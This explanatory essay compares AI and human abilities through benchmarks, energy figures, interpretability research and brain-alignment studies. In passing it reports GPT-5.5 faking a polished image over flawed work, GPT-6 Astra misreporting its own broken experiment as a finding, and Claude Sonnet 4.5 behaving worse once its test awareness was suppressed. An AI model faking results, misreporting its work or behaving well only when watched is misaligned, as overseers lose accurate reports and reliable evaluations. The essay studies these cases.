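Chatbots rely on notes and the text of the conversation instead of lasting learning. In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this is a poor substitute, and compared it to a way of teaching the saxophone in which no student would ever learn to play. One student tries to play, the teacher sends the student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason for models' poor results on the Remote Labor Index, a test that his organisation developed with Scale Labs. He said that models can't learn as they work because they have no long-term memory, according to Finance.ua's *GPT-5, Grok и Gemini не справились с реальными задачами фрилансеров* ("GPT-5, Grok and Gemini failed freelancers' real tasks").

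The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 projects that real freelancers completed for pay, including floor plans, animations and web apps. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Agents were worst at operating professional software by hand. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was still flawed. The team also tried AI judges as a cheaper alternative to human ones, but they gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved.

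Games give a more direct comparison with people. *Slay the Spire* is a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that at the hardest setting, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wins 20 percent of its runs, while top human players win an estimated 85 percent. In the game's sequel, released in 2026, GPT-6 Astra wins 35 percent and top players win about 95 percent. Those players have had many hours to learn from their defeats, whereas a model's parameters don't change as it plays. That may explain part of the difference, though nobody has isolated its effect. The models are catching up quickly, since six months earlier they could hardly win at the easiest setting.

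### Energy

A brain uses about 20 watts, or about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over the first twenty years of life. Meta reports that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. That is about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours at full power, enough to run more than 6,000 brains from birth to age twenty.

But Meta had to train the model only once, and each of those 6,000 people would have to learn everything separately. Using a trained model also takes little energy. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. If a person would need ten minutes to write the same reply, the model uses much less energy. The brain can be more efficient on hard problems. According to ARC Prize Foundation figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its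 Head Gets Dumb*, running GPT-6.2 Astra through ARC-AGI-3 cost between $4,100 and $24,200, depending on the software around the model. That price covers more than electricity, but the power for a human player's brain would cost very little.

A large energy bill says very little about what a model can do once someone has paid it.

### Acting in the physical world

Until recently, robotics was the clearest case of people being far ahead of AI. Language models can now control robots with no training for the particular task. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* describes an Anthropic demonstration in which Fable 5.2 unscrews a bottle cap and solves a puzzle cube. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored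 27.6 percent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which was built to control robots, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate.

People still have broader skills than robots. A child who can open one bottle can open most bottles, even with wet hands or in the dark, while the factory robot fails one time in 25 at a task its makers chose. But a model can more than double its score from one version to the next, so the current gap is weak evidence that the human advantage will last.

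### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested whether models could do its employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got roughly the information a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Graders used a rubric based on what Epoch expects of its staff. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

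Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 65 percent. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and shown many examples, but it produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

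In Epoch's second round, published on 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

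That last weakness would make it hard for a model to improve by checking itself. However, the finding that no model passed any task is less striking because Epoch removes tasks from the test once models can do them. After Fable 5.1 learned to make acceptable basic charts on most first tries, for example, Epoch took that task out and began to automate it.

### Whether known weaknesses rule out hidden strengths

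Weakness in one skill is evidence against strength in another only if the two usually go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but the link is much looser in models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent on Epoch's office work, yet it was the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, still finds Fable 5.2 uneven enough to call it "jagged AGI".

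A network that would fail every test described above can still find information that experts have missed. Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in 2018 that a much simpler network, trained on photographs of the retina, could tell a patient's sex. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would rank the pair correctly 97 percent of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information. The network could not hold a conversation, plan a day's work or pick up a cup. The researchers found its ability because they trained for it and measured it.

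The software around a model can also make it look weaker than it is, as in Starace's comparison of scaffolds. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter from its provider, but scored 70.3 percent with the foundation's standard software.

Some hidden abilities would still depend on skills that models have so far lacked. To run a long research programme better than any scientist, a model would have to notice when its own experiment was broken, and GPT-6 Astra failed to do that in Epoch's pilot. The evidence is therefore strongest against an unseen ability to do whole jobs better than people, although it applies only to the models and software that Epoch tried. It is very weak against a narrower ability, such as seeing a pattern in data that no person has noticed, because a network can have that ability without being able to learn on the job or manage a project.

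## How much of a network interpretability tools can read

If a network can spot a pattern that no person has noticed, the ability must lie somewhere in its parameters, so a researcher might hope to find it by examining the network part by part. The simplest way is to record what makes each neuron respond. Researchers who tried this on language models found that most neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things, and called such neurons polysemantic. For some years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is a direction in the activations that represents one property or concept. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped propose this explanation, said it was mostly wrong.

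If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers who study a network by listing its neurons will miss much of what it represents and will need other tools to untangle it. Cammarata's view implies that most neurons were already readable without those tools.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then recover the original. One network had to pass five features through two activations. When the features were present in every example, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was present in only about one example in twenty, it kept all five, representing each as a direction in the plane that pointed to a different corner of a regular pentagon.

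Suppose the features, going round the circle, are French, law, chess, cooking and baseball. A text that has only the French feature puts the two activations at a point one unit along the French spoke. To recover the features, the network measures how far that point reaches along each spoke, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The reading is 1 for French, 0.31 for its neighbours law and baseball, and −0.81 for chess and cooking. The network then subtracts 0.31 from every reading and turns negative results into zero. Only French is left, at 0.69, and larger weights can scale that back up to 1. In symbols,

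h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x is the list of five features, h is the pair of activations, the columns of W are the spokes, b is the −0.31, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The scheme can fail when two features occur together. A French article about chess puts the activations at the sum of the French and chess spokes. Those spokes are 144 degrees apart, so their sum lies on the law spoke, 0.62 units out. The reading for law is now 0.62, while those for French and chess are only 0.19 each. Only law is left after the subtraction, so the network treats the article as a legal document. But if each feature occurs independently in 5 percent of texts, two or more occur together in only 2.3 percent of them. Training therefore favours a network that represents three extra features and occasionally makes a mistake.

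A neuron in such a network looks polysemantic. If the first neuron's axis lies along the direction for French, its activation is positive for French, law and baseball, and anyone who studies that neuron alone will see three unrelated subjects.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of their toy networks, and thought it very unclear what carries over to real ones. Real networks have many more dimensions. The large Llama model has 16,384 activations per token, and in a space with that many dimensions the cosine between two randomly chosen directions is typically about 0.008, compared with 0.31 for neighbouring spokes of the pentagon. A large network could therefore use far more directions than it has dimensions, with very little interference between any two.

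### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes the activations x from one place in the model, converts them into a much longer list h in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

h = ReLU(Ax + b),  x′ = Dh + c.

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and each entry of h shows how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to make the following quantity as small as possible:

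‖x − x′‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₘ|).

The squared term grows as the rebuilt activations differ more from the real ones. The rest grows with every feature in use, so λ controls how heavily training penalizes explanations that need many features. After training, researchers collect the passages in which an entry is largest, and a person or a language model reads them and names the feature.

Early results were exciting. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature for God that researchers found in an artificially simple network with 512 neurons. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with a dictionary of 34 million features. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in answers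 about almost anything, so the feature influenced the model's behavior and didn't just correlate with the topic.

The dictionary was far from complete, though. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them. They knew some features were missing because they could ask the model about London. Researchers would not notice missing features this way for an ability that nobody had thought to ask about.

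OpenAI measured the gap another way in 2024, with a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. When the model's activations were replaced with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder therefore lost much of what separates GPT-4 from a weaker model, and an unusual ability could easily be in the part it lost.

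A dictionary can rebuild the activations perfectly and still not be the one the model uses. In the pentagon, the autoencoder can account for the French chess article with French at 1 and chess at 1, for a total of 2, or with law alone at 0.62. Both rebuild the point exactly, but the penalty is lower for law. Such an exact coincidence is unlikely in thousands of dimensions, but many different dictionaries can still do about equally well, and the training objective doesn't measure which one the model uses. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from a Llama model, starting from different random numbers, shared only about 30 percent of their features.

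Many feature labels also looked less accurate on closer inspection. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that seemed to mean God might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or even to unrelated text, and lie detectors built on these features generally did no better than simpler methods. Some newer tools don't use a dictionary of features. One is Anthropic's 2026 Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say.

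### Tracing how a model adds 36 and 59

A feature dictionary lists what a network represents but not what the network does with it. Circuit tracing tries to fill that gap by mapping which features caused which others on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

The researchers first trained a stand-in for the model, which *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, calls a replacement model. It keeps each layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens, but replaces the neurons with 30 million features across all the layers, most of which are off at any moment. For a given prompt, the researchers compare the stand-in's activations with the real ones and add back whatever is missing as "error nodes", which they can't interpret. They then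 calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, delete the weak links and group features with similar meanings.

The resulting chart is only a hypothesis about the model, because it describes the stand-in. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as predicted. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the chart showed Dallas leading to Texas, and Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

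Researchers recorded how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and labelled it by its pattern of responses. For 36 + 59, the chart showed two parallel paths. In the first, which approximated the sum, a feature for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which tracked only the last digit, a feature for numbers ending in 9 fed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which fed into a feature for sums ending in 5.

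Together the paths give 95, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so the answer is still correct if the approximate path's estimate is off by less than 5.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, but the chart for this conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers think the mismatch arose because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through whatever changes to its parameters made its answers correct. Asking a model about its methods is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are unusual.

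The feature for 6 plus 9 also turned up in places that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started around 1960, so volume n appeared in the year 1959 + n, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence, because they had predicted that particular wrong answer and the original model gave it. They did not work out how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, and left that for later work.

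Claude's method of adding numbers differs from the one taught in school, but a person can follow it. It resembles checking a restaurant bill by estimating the total and then looking at the last digit. This is less reassuring given that the researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes. A method that no person could follow would be among the other three quarters, along with the prompts on which the tool failed for more ordinary reasons.

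Circuit tracing takes the attention step as given, so it can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. When a prompt asks for the opposite of "small", the features for opposites act partly by changing what the model attends to, and the chart leaves that out. It's also hard to know why a feature wasn't found. In about half the rhyming poems they studied, researchers found features for the rhyming word active before Claude started the line. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary of features may lack the word. Lindsey and colleagues say that even where tracing worked, it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

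### The case for optimism

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, took the tracing results as a sign that the field was close to a breakthrough. He wrote that he would bet on researchers having something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years, able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced models. He acknowledged that the field had far to go. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but he thought even a small model might have a billion or more, in which case the 30 million were about 3 percent of the total. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before such a scanner was ready.

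Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that most neurons never needed untangling. He says researchers gave up on them too early because their tools were bad and they didn't think hard enough about what each neuron was for.

His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google built in 2014. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and in 2020 Cammarata and others presented it as a clear example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things. On reexamining the images, he noticed that both contain a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and the corner of a pool table, but Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* notes that a dobermann's face or a snail's shell does not activate it. Round shapes reduce its activity. Cammarata says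 InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each of which detects one pose or outline across many kinds of object.

He calls the process behind such neurons recursive generalisation: a neuron starts with one job and branches into related ones during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then also responded to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think they were unrelated. In another case, from an extract that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, a neuron in a leading model responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of apparent gibberish in web addresses. When decoded, the strings contained words with "pr".

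Superposition predicts that unrelated concepts share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalisation predicts that the concepts are related, even if the relation isn't obvious. This matters for finding unfamiliar abilities because, if Cammarata is right, a researcher who understands what a neuron started out doing has a good chance of working out what else it does.

Independent work gives some support for going back to neurons. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders partly because they expected that explaining the same behaviour would take many more neurons than autoencoder features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that it took about as few neurons as features, and used neurons to trace circuits. Using neurons also avoids the problem of studying a stand-in that differs from the model. However,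 this result is about how many units an explanation needs, not whether each unit has a single meaning.

### From 2 percent to 90 percent

Cammarata reports that people can now read a much larger share of neurons than in 2023. That year he led an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to interpret all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and it succeeded on 1.7 percent of them. In 2026 he did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimated that about 90 percent of what he calls neuron poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

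| Audit | What it counted | Share judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | a random 500 neurons | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | about 90% |

Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, and bigger models may have narrower neurons that are easier to label, as Cammarata himself argues. The figures also measure different things. A neuron's output in a modern language model can be positive or negative, and a pole is one end of that range. A neuron that is positive for legal language and negative for recipes could count as two readable poles, though it does two unrelated jobs. If 10 percent of poles fail the test, up to 20 percent of neurons could have at least one pole that fails.

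The biggest difference between the 2023 and 2026 tests is probably their standard for calling a neuron readable. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, and another copy of GPT-4 used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on further text. A neuron counted as readable if the predictions closely matched its real activity. In 2026, a neuron passed if it had one main function, allowing for offshoots. A description such as "mainly legal language" could pass the 2026 test while predicting rather badly how strongly the neuron responds to a given sentence. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the Qwen figures depend on the audit's thresholds.

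The fairest comparison is between the two audits of GPT-2 XL. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain a rise from 1.7 to 70 percent. Better tools must account for some of the rise and the looser standard for the rest, but nobody has published a breakdown. The obvious way to get one is to score the new descriptions by the 2023 method. Cammarata promised a technical companion paper, which had not appeared by October, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

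Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Christopher Potts of Stanford University and Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, were also critical, and one complaint was that the work lacked a rigorous evaluation. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to say that the famous neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share a V shape.

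That revision shows how hard it is to settle what a neuron means. "V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" because it also covers pool tables, but the neuron may respond more strongly to a cat than to an equally sharp V drawn on paper. If so, both labels are partly right, and neither would predict the neuron's activity well. People are also very good at finding something in common among examples they have already seen. To estimate how much of the 90 percent comes from that skill, a researcher could mix examples from two different neurons and ask the same labeller what single meaning they share. If the labeller often found one, the 90 percent figure would mean much less.

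Nanda also objects that even if every neuron were labelled correctly, the labels might not reveal what neurons do in combination. In the example Hindustan Times gives, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Both labels would be accurate, but neither would reveal the plan. Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates. Each neuron takes its inputs from some neurons and feeds others, so every good label narrows down the possible meanings of neighbouring neurons, as in a crossword. He expects using a nearly complete map to be easier than trying to find one vague concept, such as deception, among neurons nobody understands.

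Whether the remaining gaps can be filled is an empirical question, and AI systems can now do much of the labelling. But Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4 percent that nobody understands amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah, who heads interpretability research at Anthropic, once suggested that a large part of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter."

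### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Of the 8,064 small volumes scanned, 16 appeared to respond to the task at a common statistical threshold of the time. That threshold lets through one false positive in a thousand tests, so about eight volumes should appear active by chance. When the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the apparent activity disappeared.

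The salmon is a null model, a system known to lack the property in question. In interpretability, the natural equivalent is an untrained network with random parameters. It hasn't learned anything, so whatever a tool finds in it reflects the method or the input. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on both random and trained networks and had a language model describe the features. The descriptions scored similarly in both cases.

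One probable reason is that text already has a lot of structure before any network processes it. The word "Tuesday" starts out as a different list of numbers from every other word, and a random network will usually keep it different. An autoencoder can then find a good "Tuesday" feature in a network that has learned nothing about days of the week. Some features in trained models clearly do come from what the models learned, but the researchers conclude that average scores often don't distinguish the two kinds.

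*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues (December 2025), extends the warning to most of the field's methods, including probes and experiments that change a network's activations. They recommend treating an explanation like a statistical estimate, by stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. They also think many questions researchers ask about networks have no single right answer. Earlier, some of the same researchers searched very small networks exhaustively and found many different circuits that each reproduced the same behaviour.

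A common way to interpret a network is to propose an algorithm, look for a way to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's steps, and check that changing the activations has the effect we would expect if the network used that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, one exists that matches any network to any algorithm. A match found without limits on the translation therefore reveals nothing about the network, because the translation itself can supply the algorithm.

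The addition result holds up better than most against these criticisms. An untrained network doesn't answer sums or predict the year of a citation, so it has no right answers for researchers to change. The swap that changed the model's answer from 1995 to 1998 was also simple, and the model could have given many other years. Labels that rest only on a list of examples, like most feature names and most of Cammarata's neuron descriptions, are much more vulnerable to these criticisms.

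### Testing neuroscience on a chip

Researchers can use random networks to test whether a method finds things that aren't there, but they need a system that somebody already understands to test whether it finds what is there. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the MOS 6502, a 1975 microprocessor that powered early Apple computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, then studied it with standard neuroscience methods.

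One of these was to disable the chip's transistors one at a time and see what stopped working. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. Every transistor does a small, general job, such as helping to add two binary digits, and the games differ in which of those jobs they need. A neuroscientist who found that some transistors mattered only for *Donkey Kong* might wrongly conclude that they were responsible for *Donkey Kong*.

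Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed what was on the screen, as neuroscientists look for cells that follow what an animal sees. Some closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although their real role was only indirectly related to brightness. The methods found real patterns in complete, noise-free recordings but didn't produce anything like an engineer's account, in which circuits for arithmetic and memory carry out a program.

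Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Jonas and Kording, because they can run many more kinds of experiment and often choose prompts that separate one hypothesis from another. But a "cooking neuron" might be as misleading as a *Donkey Kong* transistor. It may do a more general job that happens to matter more for cooking texts than for others, and a researcher who relied on the label would underestimate what else the network can do with it. For example, the published description of Cammarata's V-shape neuron was for six years a list of objects that happened to contain its shape.

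### Settling for narrower questions

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had changed course before Cammarata's essay came out. In March 2025 it reported that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, particularly kinds of request that were not in the training data, and it cut back its work on autoencoders. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it explained that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead start from specific safety problems, try the simplest method first, and judge progress by results on tasks where it could measure success.

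One of its examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be watched could pass a safety evaluation and still be dangerous. Anthropic's researchers compared activations from different prompts to find directions associated with noticing a test, then suppressed those directions while the model worked. Its behaviour became somewhat worse, so the researchers learned something useful about the evaluation without having a map of the model.

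The main argument for this approach is that developers release new models every few months and need answers in that time. But researchers had been trying to reverse-engineer large language models for only about four years, a short time for judging such an ambitious project. The case for patience is stronger now that AI agents can do much of the labelling.

The choice also affects which abilities researchers are likely to find. To train a probe, researchers have to collect examples with and without a property, so they must already have thought of that property. Probes therefore suit dangers people can already name, such as deception or help with building weapons. To find an ability nobody has imagined, researchers would need something much closer to the complete map that Nanda's team stopped trying to draw.

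## What similarity to brain activity says about capability

Some researchers compare networks with brains directly, without trying to label every neuron. They record people's brain activity during reading or listening, give a language model the same text, and measure how well the model's activations predict the recordings. The predictions are good enough that some scientists think artificial networks have arrived at the brain's own representations and algorithms, according to the forum post *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*

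Accurate prediction of brain activity shows only that a model shares some information with the brain. The model could contain any amount of other information and predict that activity equally well.

### How researchers measure brain alignment

Researchers call the accuracy of these predictions the model's brain alignment. Many studies use functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and produces an image of the whole brain about every two seconds. Each image consists of small blocks called voxels. For each voxel, researchers fit a formula that predicts its signal from the model's activations:

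ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x's are the activations for the words the person was hearing. They choose the weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

The first term is the error in predicting the recorded signal y. The second penalises large weights, which helps keep the formula from fitting noise. The researchers then predict the signal for a part of the story they left out of the fitting, and calculate the correlation r between prediction and recording. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

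Even a perfect model's correlation with brain scans would be well below 1, because scans are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation the recordings allow, often by checking how well other people's scans predict one person's. They then divide the model's correlation by this ceiling. For example, *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.213 for a version of Llama 2 and a ceiling of 0.251, which gives a normalized score of 0.213 / 0.251 = 0.85.

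Despite its score of 85 percent, Llama 2 explained only about 4.5 percent of the variation in the brain signal, because the share of variation a prediction explains is the square of the correlation. The ceiling was about 6.3 percent. The score leaves out the 94 percent above that ceiling, which is partly noise and partly activity that differs from one listener to the next.

The main alternative is representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitted weights. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used it on scans of 170 people who had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Each person saw only about 23 objects, too few to fit weights well. The researchers instead calculated how much the brain's response differed between each pair of objects, and did the same for the model's activations. If the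 brain responds similarly to a kite and a flag but differently to a brick, a brain-like model should too. 23 objects make 253 pairs, and the score is the rank correlation between the brain's differences and the model's across those pairs.

*Only Brains Align with Brains*, a study of vision models, notes that the ranking of models by similarity to brain activity depends on which measure researchers choose. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tried a third measure, centered kernel alignment, and found that a model that processed random strings of tokens scored about as well as one that processed the text people had read.

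### Evidence that models process language as brains do

A high score doesn't show whether a model and a brain go through similar steps. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, using magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields and can follow changes within a fraction of a second.

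The researchers gave the same text to 22 language models. For each of nine layers in a model, they measured how long after the start of a word brain activity best matched that layer. Deeper layers matched later activity. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99.

Untrained models didn't show this pattern. Among eight models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 for the smallest, with 14 million parameters, to 0.96 for the largest, with 12 billion. In one model, the correlation also rose with context, from 0.19 when the model received each word alone to 0.93 when it received 1,000 words of context. The pattern also held for words that were hard to predict, so it probably doesn't arise only because models and brains both anticipate the next word.

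The 0.99 figure, however, describes the order of nine layers, not how closely any of them matched the brain. A system that starts with the word itself and gradually brings in the surrounding text might well produce the same order, whatever it computed at each stage. The order therefore suggests a similar broad sequence, but the methods within that sequence could still differ widely.

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) ran an experiment in which they further trained three small language models so that their activations became worse at predicting brain scans, while the models stayed good at predicting text. The scans came from eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who had read stories from a radio show. To account for the effects of the extra training itself, they trained control models the same way but scrambled the order of the scans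 so that they no longer matched the text.

On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other language skills, the control models beat the misaligned ones significantly more often than the reverse. Training models to predict the brain better improved results relative to the controls, but unevenly. With GPT-2, the result narrowly missed statistical significance for the *Harry Potter* scans and was inconsistent for the radio stories. In some settings, the original model, with no extra training, did better than the one trained to match the brain.

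The experiment is good evidence that the information used to predict brain activity is also useful for language. This is not very surprising, because activity in the brain's language regions depends on grammar and meaning, so a training procedure that removes whatever predicts this activity will probably remove some information about grammar and meaning too. The same would happen even if the model processed language quite differently from a brain, as long as both represented the same facts about a sentence.

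### Simpler explanations for the scores

Some of the most influential results depended on a mistake. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL explained all the variation that the noise ceiling allowed in one set of brain recordings, and that models better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the three datasets behind those claims in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*.

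In one dataset, people read short passages a sentence at a time. The 2021 study put sentences into the fitting set or the test set at random, so the second and fourth sentences of a passage might be in one and the third in the other. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline model that had no information about the words and only represented sentences from the same passage as similar. On all three datasets, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better.

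When the researchers held out whole passages or stories instead, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero. Sentence or word position, word rate and, in one dataset, a fixed list of numbers for each word accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation that GPT-2 XL still explained. The link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity largely disappeared. Position and word rate explained almost everything that an untrained GPT-2 XL had seemed to predict.

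This doesn't discredit the whole field. Of 28 studies that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed on other recordings, only one had shuffled its data in this way. Position may also reflect something real, because activity in some parts of the brain builds up as a sentence's meaning does. And Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the match appears only in models trained on human language, which would be odd if word timing fully explained the match. However, Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, tested a set of model representations against a stricter series of controls and found that none passed.

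Studies that hold out data properly can still find little sign of shared computation. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages. But the main model's 12 layers predicted most regions about equally well, although its representations changed steadily from layer to layer. The study found no consistent progression from early layers best predicting sensory regions to late layers best predicting regions that handle complex meaning.

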